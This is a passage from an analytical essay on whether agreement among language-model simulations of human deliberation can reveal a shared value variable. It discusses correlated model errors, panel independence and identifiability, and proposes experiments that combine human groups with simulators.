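On half of the questions V and S coincide, and every run gives the same answer. On the other half, two runs agree if both follow S (probability 0.64) or both follow V (0.04), so they agree 68 percent of the time. Overall, two runs agree on 84 percent of questions and share 1 − h(0.16) ≈ 0.37 bits of information.

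If Ann's run comes from one simulator and Ben's from another with an independent prior, only V links the two runs. Both follow V 4 percent of the time, and otherwise they agree only by chance. They agree on 52 percent of questions and share about 0.001 bits, so nearly all of the 0.37 bits came from S.

An investigator who has only the first simulator, and who tests V and S as candidate latents, would get these errors:

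| Candidate latent | m | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| V | 0.342 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

S is the better latent by every measure. Repetition removed most of the noise from people's conclusions earlier, but here it reduces agreement with V. A single run matches V on 60 percent of questions, while the majority of nine runs matches it on only 51 percent, because the majority answer is almost always S.

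Larger batches recover V and S together, but the data don't show which variable is which. With thousands of runs per question, the share of yes answers will be close to 0, 20, 80 or 100 percent, and each of these corresponds to one combination of V and S. Two such batches have an almost perfect natural latent of 2 bits, which contains both variables. If a good simulator instead followed V with probability 0.8 and S with probability 0.2, two runs would still agree 84 percent of the time and share 0.37 bits, and the same four percentages would appear equally often. Every possible set of results has the same probability under either simulator.

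Statisticians call a model like this unidentified. Nora and Felix could have settled their dispute about convergence by seeing 100 of Ann's and Ben's answers. Here, with a million runs, the investigator could measure the two weights precisely, as 0.8 and 0.2, but still would not know which one belonged to people's values.

A second simulator would help if its prior were independent of the first's. If both simulators follow V with probability 0.8, their runs agree 82 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent if both mostly follow their own priors. The value of a second simulator therefore depends heavily on whether the priors of real models are independent.

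### Wrong answers that models share

Questions of fact have an answer key, unlike questions of value, so we can use them to see something like S directly. The truth explains why two models agree on a right answer, but something else must explain why they agree on a wrong one.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option can tempt both people and models more than the others. But a model from Google and one from the company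 Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, though the difference was only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. Better simulators may therefore be less independent of one another than worse ones.

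The trend continues in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses to a prompt was better and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival developers, each chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

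A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that n judges are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three models this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Using models from different developers made little difference, since errors correlated at 0.42 across developers and at 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. On a second dataset, about safety, the three rivals matched the reference labels only 71 percent of the time, and their disagreements with the labels correlated at 0.60. This dataset is closer to the case of values, because its labels record which response someone preferred.

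*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with older models and more of them. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges. Human annotators were worth 5.8, so people don't judge independently either, but they come closer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, though independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. Across three datasets, at least two thirds of the panel's shortfall in accuracy remained after Kohli allowed for question difficulty, so hard questions can't explain much of it. A bigger panel would help little, because at the average correlation Kohli measured, 0.39, no number of models could be worth more than 2.6 independent judges.

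Researchers disagree about how much the developer matters. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper about labeling products for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Capability may matter more than the developer. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones, and adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also found that replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones could make the panel more accurate and more independent.

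To see what such correlations could do in a search for V, suppose the priors of two simulators were correlated to the same degree as these models' errors. As before, each run follows its simulator's prior with probability 0.8 and V otherwise:

| Correlation between the two priors | How often two runs agree | Information they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one simulator) | 84% | 0.37 bits |
| 0.56 (rival frontier models) | 70% | 0.12 bits |
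| 0.07 (a frontier model and a small open one) | 54% | 0.005 bits |
| 0 (independent) | 52% | 0.001 bits |

V has the same small influence in every row. An investigator who assumed that two rival frontier models were independent simulators would estimate that influence at 0.12 bits, about a hundred times its true value.

Nobody has shown why the errors correlate. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, use similar architectures and tune their models on people's ratings in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) offers these three explanations for an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some models may also have learned from text that other models wrote. Hossain and colleagues tested the tuning explanation by giving three small models extra training on preferences. The models' errors became slightly less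 correlated, so that kind of training is unlikely to be the whole cause.

### Similar answers to open questions

Many questions that people would reflect on are open-ended, and models give similar answers to these too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 requests with no single right answer. Answers from different models had an average similarity in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82, and the researchers warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity.

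Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look alike even if they contain different ideas. They measured such pairs, and 20 to 32 percent had a similarity above 0.8, the level the earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither team collected answers from people, so we don't know whether models are more alike than people are.

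This is the fixed-question problem in another form. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. A person who already knows that models usually make this comparison learns almost nothing about the next answer from the last one. The comparison is ancient, and models presumably learned it from human writers. In the same study, changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, so an investigator can weaken S somewhat without training a new model.

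### Swapping the models in a simulated council

The most direct way to test for spurious redundancy is to keep the simulated viewpoints and change the models behind them. Sela (2026) did this in *Preserving Disagreement*, using a system called the AI Council. Three agents argue for three policy options. Seven evaluators, each told to judge from a viewpoint such as security or simplicity, then read the debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. In 25 runs on each of two policy problems, one small model, Mistral-7B, played every part. In another 35 runs on each problem, the evaluators used seven different models of similar size.

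Sela measured first-choice concentration, which is 100 percent if all seven evaluators prefer the same option and about 14 percent if they split as evenly as they can, three, two and two. The average fell sharply when the models differed:

| Policy problem | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% |

In votes, average support for the most popular option fell from 5.6 to 4.5 of the seven evaluators on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing.

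On housing, the single-model council, which used Mistral-7B, chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs. The mixed council chose it in 12 of 35 and rent control in 15. The mixed council's one evaluator that still used Mistral-7B picked public housing 91 percent of the time. The apparent consensus of seven viewpoints therefore seems to have been one model's preference. However, that evaluator always had the pragmatic viewpoint, which may favor public housing whatever the model. Sela also changed the models that conducted the debate, which may explain part of the difference. Only one model was tried as the baseline, and the size of the effect could differ a lot with another.

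Child welfare is harder to interpret. An intensive program of support for families won all 25 single-model runs and 32 of the 35 mixed ones, so the agreement survived the change of models. The agreement might come from V, since the program offered families more help than the alternatives and most people might prefer it however long they deliberated. Or it might come from a leaning towards options of that kind in all seven models. Sela rewrote the descriptions to make the options equally attractive, found no real change in concentration, and concluded that the evaluators were responding to the same persuasive debate.

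The naming problem therefore returns when we compare several models. Suppose each run follows V with probability 0.2, a lean common to all models with probability 0.5, and its own model's lean with probability 0.3. Two runs of one model agree 69 percent of the time, and runs of two different models agree about 65 percent of the time. If we swap the names of V and the common lean, the data stay the same for any number of models. Using many models removes the leans peculiar to each, but whatever they all share could still be either V or a prior.

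### Agreement that models reach by talking

Runs can also agree because they influence each other. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,000 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the dilemmas that had most divided the forum's members. Each model picked one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was.

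Before any discussion, pairs of models agreed on 53 to 66 percent of the dilemmas, but much of that agreement follows from how often each model uses each verdict. In the pairing of GPT-4.1 with Claude, GPT-4.1 cleared the writer in about 79 percent of cases and Claude in about 56 percent. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have cleared the writer in 44 percent of cases. They actually agreed in 66 percent, so their verdicts share some information, but less than that figure suggests.

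The models then saw each other's reasons and could revise their verdicts for up to three more rounds. Depending on the pair, they ended in agreement on roughly 83 to 91 percent of the dilemmas. GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict in these debates, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent. When the models spoke in turn instead, the order mattered a lot. GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90 percent of cases when it spoke after Claude, but Claude agreed immediately in only 40 percent when it spoke after GPT-4.1.

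When two models began a debate in disagreement and ended in consensus, the values they cited also became 30 to 60 percent more similar. An investigator who read only the final statements might conclude that both models had found the same underlying principle, when one had adopted the other's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so repeating it could change the results for individual dilemmas. But the effect of speaking order is too large to ignore, so an investigator should keep simulated runs separate, as she would human groups.

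### Do models converge on moral values?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how strongly each of many models preferred one outcome to another, and found that larger models had more similar preferences. The paper suggests that the training text is responsible. However, Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire from moral psychology and found that models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grew with capability. The studies measure different things, so both could be right, but neither supports the idea that models converge on human values as they improve.

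*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most models agreed on a moral position that its sample of ordinary people did not share. These models strongly rejected harming one person to help others and strongly endorsed impartial concern for everyone's welfare. This combination also matched no moral theory the researchers considered, and they call it an "artificial moral criteria". The larger models were closer to the human sample.

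The result applies to Ann and Ben because their question, whether people born a thousand years from now matter as much as we do, is largely about impartial concern. If a simulator leans strongly towards impartiality, simulated people of every background would tend to say yes, and their agreement would be easy to mistake for V. A defender of simulation could answer that the people in the human sample had not reflected for a thousand years, and that the models might be closer to what reflective people would say. That is possible, but the agreement among models doesn't support it, because a lean alone would produce the same agreement.

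People readily see convergence in such data, as a small amateur experiment shows. The experimenter asked open models to imagine running a mining company on another planet and decide from first principles whether to use an intelligent native species as unpaid labor. The smallest model rejected the plan on moral grounds in 10 of 20 trials, and a model four times its size did so in 16. The experimenter tentatively took this as a sign that models with enough reasoning ability converge on the same values.

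This reading has two problems. The experiment posed only one question, and nearly anyone could have predicted that a capable model would object to slavery, so we learn almost nothing from the agreement. A larger model may also have absorbed more of what people have written against slavery. The experimenter acknowledged that the models' later training might have affected the answers, and suggested repeating the test on a model without that training. That would be worth doing, but the model would still have the bias of the text it was first trained on.

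### Is a prior learned from human writing evidence about human values?

The best reply to the worry about S also relies on the lean that comes from the original text. People's values influence what they write, and models learn from that writing. On this view, V shaped the writing, the writing shaped S, and S shapes the runs, so S would pass on V's influence rather than compete with it.

The reply works if S tracks V. Suppose S matches V on 90 percent of questions and every run follows S. Then every run also matches V on 90 percent of questions, and the simulator is a useful guide to what people would conclude. But a million runs leave 0.469 bits of V unknown, the same as one run. By the central theorem, S determines every variable that we could read off each run, up to the redundancy errors, so simulated runs can't contain anything about V that is missing from S.

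The same limit applies to models from different developers. If ten companies train models on the same writing and the models all arrive at the same S, their unanimous yes is wrong one time in ten. Ten independent observers, each right 90 percent of the time, would be wrong in only about one of every 3.5 billion unanimous verdicts. So even if human writing is excellent evidence about human values, ten models that learned the same S from it provide no more evidence than one.

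Whether S tracks V depends on the question. A model trained only on books printed before 1700 would very probably lean towards accepting slavery, whichever person it simulated. If people would reject slavery after long reflection, that model's S would be wrong about V on one of the most important questions. We can't list the questions on which today's writing is equally wrong.

Most of the available evidence is about how well models match people as they are now. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human choices on a set of moral dilemmas, and found that making a model ten times larger reduced its distance from people's preferences by about 21 percent. The paper leaves open whether larger models are converging on a widely shared moral outlook or only becoming more consistent. Even if they are converging on a shared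 outlook, S would be approaching people's present judgments, and V may include conclusions that people would reach only after changing their minds.

Models can also inherit people's mistakes. Spiro compared how overconfident or overcautious models were on each topic with how human forecasters had done before ChatGPT appeared. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. With only five topics this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that S contains human bias along with human knowledge. The combined forecasts of the human participants were far more accurate than any of the three models' forecasts, so learning from what people have written evidently did not give the models everything a group of careful people could work out.

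Later training can also move S away from the writing, because developers train their models to answer in particular ways that differ from one developer to another. On the forum dilemmas, where people disagreed most, GPT-4.1 found the poster not at fault far more often than Claude or Gemini did. At least some of those leanings must come from something other than the text the three models share.

The reply is therefore most convincing for questions that people have argued over for centuries and largely settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. Those questions add little to V, because everyone can already predict the answer. Most of V's content would come from questions that still divide thoughtful writers, and on those S may depend on which texts a developer happened to include or how it wanted its model to sound.

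## What data would show that a shared value variable exists?

Simulator runs alone can't show whether the simulators agree because of V or because of a bias they share, no matter how many simulators are used. Human groups can help if the participants don't consult language models while they deliberate, because then no simulator writes their conclusions. No published study seems to have combined the two kinds of evidence to look for V. The design below is a proposal, built mostly from methods developed for other purposes.

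### Questions, people, starting conditions and simulators

A crossed design combines every level of each factor with every level of the others. A baker who tries three flours at four oven temperatures bakes twelve loaves, and can then tell the effect of the flour from the effect of the oven. A search for V would cross four factors:

- **Questions.** The list might have 1,000 value questions whose reflective answers nobody can predict, and 600 control questions on which people should have no shared view.
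- **People.** These should come from societies that have had as little contact as possible. Each gives a long interview, which the simulators use.
- **Starting conditions.** These include the reading list, its order, and whether a person deliberates with allies or critics.
- **Simulators.** Four models might be enough if they come from different developers and differ in size.

Human groups answer the same questions under the same range of starting conditions. A person can deliberate on a question only once, so a lottery decides which group gets which condition. The Dallas participants covered 47 proposals in a long weekend. At that rate, 1,600 questions would fill 35 weekend agendas. If 18 groups of 13 people worked through each agenda, the project would need about 8,200 people, roughly 16 times as many as the Dallas event. That would be expensive but possible.

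For each question, the investigator then has six verdicts. One comes from each simulator and is the majority verdict of nine separate simulated groups. The other two come from the 18 human groups, which the investigator splits into two batches of nine, taking the majority in each. A candidate for V must be recoverable from each of the six verdicts alone, and it must explain what all six share. The investigator should choose the candidate using half of the questions and test it on the other half, because a rule that fits one set of answers by luck will probably fail on a fresh set.

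### Comparing the errors with the floor

The investigator first estimates m, r1 and r2 for each pair of verdicts. Noise puts a floor under these errors even if V exists, so an estimate means little until we compare it with the lowest total that any candidate could reach. A constant latent is the other benchmark, since a candidate that does no better than a constant explains nothing. For two yes-or-no verdicts with both answers equally common, the benchmarks are:

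| How often the verdicts disagree | Lowest total error of any non-constant function of the verdicts | Total error of a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.141 | 0.859 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 18% | 0.680 | 0.320 |

If the human and simulated verdicts disagree on 10 percent of questions, the best possible candidate beats a constant by only 0.06 bits. With 1,000 questions, the typical sampling error in that estimate is about 0.03 bits, so the investigator could hardly tell a good V from a constant. At 2 percent disagreement, the best possible candidate's advantage is more than 0.7 bits. Reducing noise through larger batches is therefore more urgent than finding a better candidate.

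A candidate with many possible values also inflates the estimate of m. If the answers have five possible values and V has 20, estimates of m from samples of 1,000 questions average about 0.23 bits even when V explains everything.

### Three observables that explain one another

An investigator can also look for a natural latent before she has any candidate. The forum post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposes searching a dataset for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. All three of these quantities should then be close to zero:

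I(X1; X2 | X3), I(X1; X3 | X2) and I(X2; X3 | X1)

If we treat X3 as the latent, the first quantity is its mediation error and the other two are its redundancy errors in the stochastic form. So X3 is a stochastic natural latent over X1 and X2. Likewise, X1 is one over X2 and X3, and X2 is one over X1 and X3. One of the post's authors confirms in the comments that the test is easy because the variables themselves serve as the latent.

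For example, suppose V is a fair bit and three deliberations each report it correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. Each of the three quantities is then about 0.091 bits. If each observable is instead the majority verdict of nine such deliberations, each quantity falls to about 0.007 bits. The investigator can then take the common verdict as a candidate and measure its deterministic errors directly. The theorem linking the two forms of redundancy is too weak to help, since even with a constant of 96 its bound here would be about 2 bits.

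Three unrelated variables also pass the test, because no pair shares any information that needs explaining. The investigator must therefore check that each pair shares a lot of information. Three batches from one simulator would pass as well, so at least one of the three observables should come from humans.

One human batch isn't enough, however. Suppose simulators A and B always agree with each other and match each human batch on 90 percent of questions. Two explanations fit. The simulators may share a leaning that departs from V on one question in ten, while the human batches report V exactly. Or the simulators may report V exactly, while each human batch makes an independent error on one question in ten. A second human batch distinguishes these cases:

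| Measurement | Simulators share a leaning | Human batches are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 100% | 100% |
| A agrees with either human batch | 90% | 90% |
| Bits that A and B share, given one human batch | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| The two human batches agree | 100% | 82% |
| Bits that the human batches share, given A | 0.469 | 0 |

With only one human batch, the investigator would have just the first three rows, which are identical in the two cases. The last two rows show whether the human groups share something that the simulators miss.

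### Leaving out a simulator

If the candidate for V is the majority of all six verdicts, each verdict helps define the variable it is supposed to reveal. To avoid this, the investigator leaves out one simulator, computes the candidate from the remaining verdicts, and checks whether it can be recovered from the omitted simulator's runs. She then repeats this for each simulator and for the human batches.

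She should leave out whole families of models. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also process images, chose the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. If the study included both, leaving out only one would change almost nothing, because the other would still contribute the same leaning.

If the candidate variable remains when any one family is left out, no single family is responsible for it. It could still come from text that every developer used, so the investigator also has to change what a simulator learned.

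### Changing what a simulator has learned

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, show how such a test could work. They wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents and had agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third, "default" agent had only the instruction "You are an American". After each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over 40 debates on each topic.

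The default agent hardly moved, while the partisans drifted towards it, even in debates where it took no part. When Republicans talked only to other Republicans, they became more moderate, whereas like-minded human groups usually become more extreme. The default agent is a rough measure of S, so a search for the shared value variable V should include a person with no biography in every simulation. If the simulated Ann always reaches the same conclusion as this person, her interview has made no difference.

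Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model itself by training Mistral 7B, a small model, on 2,000 answers from a partisan agent, 20 for each of 100 political questions. The training took under ten minutes. The agents kept their original life stories, but after training on Republican answers their positions became more Republican. The default agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 1.9 and 5.1, depending on the training settings, and to 0.4 when the researchers added a second stage that taught the model to prefer Republican answers. The model still kept most of its knowledge after the second stage, as its score on a broad test fell only from 59 to 57 percent.

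In a search for V, the retrained model would count as another simulator. If the candidate can be recovered from the original's runs but not from the retrained model's, it probably belongs to S. If the candidate does not change, the investigator should check that the blank person's answers did. If they did not, the training may have been too weak.

A failure under retraining is hard to interpret, because heavy enough training could destroy a model's knowledge of people along with its leanings. A more informative but much more expensive test would be to train two models from scratch on writing from societies that had little contact with each other. If those models agreed, it would be hard to attribute the agreement to text they had both read.

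### Questions that should have no shared answer

Control questions measure how much agreement the procedure produces when reflection gives no reason to prefer either answer. For example, the investigator could ask which of two equally old and equally damaged jars a museum should keep if it has room for only one. Separate groups should choose independently once the investigator randomizes the labels and the order. If simulators A and B still make matching choices, the shared information comes from something other than V.

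The control questions have to resemble the value questions in length, subject and form. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues used too easy a baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. A value question about museums should therefore be paired with a control question about jars that has the same number of options and the same briefing length.

The investigator also needs to know how much agreement to expect by chance. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice problems that all 37 tested models got wrong. Each problem had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among these at random, the most popular one would have drawn nearly 23 percent of the models on average. That is more than the 11 percent expected for any particular option, because some option always gets more than its share by luck. On one problem all 37 models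 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

About 570 controls are enough to detect 0.01 bits of shared information 80 percent of the time, if yes and no are equally common and the investigator accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate. But subtracting the controls' shared information from that of the value questions would be a mistake, because S may be much stronger on the value questions than the controls suggest. Developers train their models to answer moral questions in particular ways and probably give jars no attention.

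A better control would be a moral or political question on which separate human groups are known to reach unrelated results. The parallel-worlds experiment supplies some, since chance largely decided which party favored which statement. If simulated worlds consistently put the same party on the same side, the investigator has measured spurious redundancy on political questions as well as on the jar questions. Human groups should answer the jar questions too, in case people do have a common preference.

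### Longer deliberations

If reflection leads people towards V, separate groups should disagree less the longer they deliberate, and the errors should fall. The investigator could test this by having some groups deliberate for an evening, some for a weekend and some for a month, all with the same questions and materials.

This test is nearly useless if it is run only on simulated groups. In the partisan debates, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that attitudes changed most during the first three replies and only slightly after the ninth. The errors would therefore fall and then level off as the agents settled on the model's default view, which is the same pattern we would expect if V existed. Falling errors are informative only if the human batches also come to agree with each other, and with the simulators, as the deliberations lengthen. There seems to be little research on whether longer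 human deliberations bring separate groups closer together.

### Reading the pattern

The tests are most useful together, because several causes can produce the same result on any one of them:

| Where the verdicts agree | Reading |
|---|---|
| Only among runs of one simulator | The agreement comes from that model's own leaning. It isn't evidence for V. |
| Across simulators, but not with the human groups | The simulators probably share a prior, unless the human batches also disagree with each other, in which case the human data are too noisy to show anything. |
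| Between the human batches, but not with the simulators | A shared variable may exist, and the simulators fail to capture it. |
| Across simulators and human groups, and on the control questions too | Something in the procedure produces agreement, such as the wording, the briefing or a habit common to people and models. |
| Across simulators and human groups, but not on the controls | This is the best evidence for a shared variable, at the lengths and among the people tested. |

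Even the pattern in the last row could come from a shared briefing or shared local customs. The design therefore varies the reading list and the society so the investigator can check whether the agreement persists.

### How much a sample can certify

Yes-or-no verdicts leave out most of what a deliberation produces, so an investigator might prefer to treat Ann's whole final statement as the observable, or her answers to every question at once. But it's much harder to show that such rich observables share a lot of information.

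McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit for any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a method takes N independent samples and reports a figure that, for every possible distribution, is 99 percent certain not to exceed the true mutual information. Then for N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96, the figure will be no higher than

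2 ln N + 5

This limit is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The method can certify at most about 27 bits with 1,000 samples and about 47 with a million. Certifying 1,000 bits would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples. The limit doesn't matter for yes-or-no verdicts, which can share at most 1 bit, but it rules out certifying that two long statements share hundreds of bits.

The reason is easiest to see with entropy, since two variables can never share more information than either contains. If an investigator collects 1,000 final statements and no two are identical, the sample can't show whether they came from a pool of a few million possible statements or from an endless one. A cautious method has to allow for the smaller pool. The size of that pool grows as the square of the sample size N, so its logarithm gives the 2 ln N.

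A sample can't rule out large amounts of shared information either. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If Ann's and Ben's million-bit lists of answers were identical whenever that event occurred and unrelated otherwise, they would share about 1,000 bits on average, and the investigator might see no sign of it. Nora and Felix disagreed about such a possibility.

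McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict Ann's statement without Ben's statement and another to predict it with Ben's statement. The improvement in prediction is an estimate of how much information the two statements share. This estimate has no guarantee and can be too high or too low, but in their experiments it outperformed methods that estimate lower bounds. It is safer to choose a few values for coding each conclusion before collecting the data, which limits how much information the coded conclusions can share and makes simple counting reliable.

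The mediation condition has a similar problem when V is continuous. If V takes only a few values, the investigator can group the questions by value and test whether the verdicts are independent within each group. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that such tests control false alarms at every sample size and reach the right answer with enough data.

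Suppose V is a weight between 0 and 1. Ann's and Ben's verdicts might seem related when the weight is known to three decimal places but be independent when it is known to thirty, because the later digits hold the missing information. A test that uses only the first few digits can't distinguish this case from real dependence. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), Shah and Peters proved that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5 percent for every continuous distribution, it detects real dependence no more than 5 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

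Sutherland considered a weaker requirement, under which a test may raise more false alarms in small samples as long as its false alarm rate eventually settles at 5 percent for each distribution. However much data it has, any such test still flags some dependent distributions barely more than 5 percent of the time. But Sutherland constructs a test that eventually detects all dependence above a size chosen in advance. An investigator with a continuous V should therefore state how much unexplained agreement she would tolerate. She could also assume that the verdicts change smoothly with V and pool questions with similar values, an approach that *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) develops.

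### Programs that search for the latent

Nobody has to guess V by hand. Two existing methods search data for variables that resemble the two halves of a natural latent.

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, look for the redundant information in two views of the same thing. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. Theirs divides those numbers into a common part and a separate part for each view. The common part must be nearly the same whichever view it is computed from. Training penalizes information in the separate parts more heavily than information in the common part, so anything the views share tends to end up in the common part.

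The researchers tested this on pairs of computer-generated pictures that had the same shape, size and viewing angle but independently chosen colors. The common part contained 1.98 of the 2 bits about shape, 2.73 of the 3 bits about size and 3.83 of the 3.91 bits about angle, and nothing about the colors. In a search for V, the two pictures could be replaced by the statements of a human group and a simulated group on the same question.

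Unlike pictures, deliberations don't come with known answers. Kleinman and colleagues note that the network's estimate of the common information is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true amount. Their theorem guarantees only that the common part as a whole separates from the rest, and the network may not separate the variables inside it. If every view reflected both V and S, the network would put both in the common part, so the naming problem would remain.

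CorEx, which Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, introduced, looks for the mediating half. It starts from total correlation, which extends mutual information to any number of variables:

TC(X1, …, Xn) = H(X1) + … + H(Xn) − H(X1, …, Xn)

Total correlation is zero only if all the variables are independent. CorEx searches for a latent that makes the total correlation given that latent as small as possible, and whatever correlation remains is the mediation error for n observables. If one latent isn't enough, CorEx sorts the observables into groups and finds a latent for each group.

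Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran their method, CorEx, on about 10,000 people's answers to 50 statements from a personality questionnaire. Without being given the number of groups, it sorted the statements into five that exactly matched the five traits the questionnaire was designed to measure. None of the other methods they tried got all five right, even when given the number of groups.

But psychologists had written the questionnaire to measure those five traits, so they partly created the structure themselves. Whoever writes the value questions could do the same. When CorEx analyzed DNA from 952 people, its latents closely matched sex and regional ancestry. Those are real common causes, but the equivalent for people's conclusions would be local tradition. CorEx also guarantees only a solution that small changes can't improve, so a much better one might exist.

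CorEx doesn't require redundancy either. In one of its successful tests, the researchers spread each latent's signal so thinly that no single observable could reveal it. An investigator would have to check separately that whatever CorEx finds can be recovered from each simulator and each human batch.

Both programs need to be tested on data where the answer is known. The investigator could plant a shared variable by adding difficult logic puzzles that careful groups should all solve the same way. If a program misses the solutions the groups share, its failure to find V among the value questions is only weak evidence that V doesn't exist.

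### What would count against V

A search could find nothing even if V exists, because bad simulators could disagree where people would converge, and noisy human batches could hide real agreement. The strongest evidence against V would be human groups that agree within each society but not between societies. Suppose nine groups from one society almost always agree with nine others from the same society, so noise is low, but their conclusions share no information with those of groups from a distant society, even after a month's deliberation. Each society would then have its own variable, with none common to both. It would also count against V if separate groups drifted further apart the longer they deliberated, or if every candidate failed whenever the investigator retrained a simulator or gave the human groups different reading.

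A defender of V could always explain disagreement between the groups by saying they needed more time. To make the claim testable, the defender has to commit beforehand to a length of deliberation and a maximum rate of disagreement, for example that separate human groups will disagree on fewer than 15 percent of the value questions after a month. If the groups disagree on 25 percent, the prediction was wrong, whatever might have happened in a second month.

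Long deliberations are where the data run out. Suppose two human batches disagree on 30 percent of questions after one day, about 25 percent after three days and 21 percent after ten. Two simple curves fit these figures almost equally well. On one, disagreement levels off at 20.5 percent. On the other, it keeps falling in proportion to time raised to the power −0.15:

| Length | Disagreement if it levels off | Disagreement if it keeps falling |
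|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 days | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 10 days | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| 30 days | 20.5% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 years | 20.5% | 4.4% |

With 1,000 questions, each percentage has a typical sampling error of more than one point, so ten days of data can't distinguish the curves. After a thousand years, the two batches would share 0.27 bits of information under the first curve and 0.74 under the second, and V would be a far better natural latent under the second.

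Data from a month's deliberation would begin to distinguish these curves, but other pairs of curves agree for a month and separate later. Investigators can build up a record by using the weekend's results to predict the month's and then checking the predictions. That extends the length of deliberation tenfold, from three days to thirty, but going from thirty days to a thousand years extends it about 12,000-fold. No experiment can check that longer step, and a slow process that began only in the second century of reflection would not appear in any of the data.

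## Would such a variable be what people value?

Suppose the search succeeds, and separate human groups from distant societies agree on most of the value questions after a month, the simulators match them, and the groups choose between the jars independently. We then have a variable V that mediates between different people's conclusions and can be read off any one person's. Mediation and redundancy only describe how V relates to the conclusions, so we still need a reason to think V is what people value.

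### What else could produce the agreement

People could all share a bias. Most of us feel little more for 200,000 flood victims than for 2,000. If that bias survived a thousand years of reflection, every group would give large disasters too little weight, and V would include the mistake. The investigator could vary the society and the reading list and still not notice the mistake, because every group would be human.

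A persuasive but mistaken argument could have the same effect. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. It convinced other mathematicians for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. A moral argument with a flaw too subtle for any human to find would convince every group, however long they deliberated, so their agreement would not show that the argument was sound.

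Common culture is hard to rule out, because trade, empire and religion have carried some ideas almost everywhere. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis collected quotations from many civilizations to show that their moralities were broadly similar. Carlsmith notes in an essay on the book that the quotations illustrate this claim but don't establish it. Even if the similarity is real, it could come from contact between civilizations.

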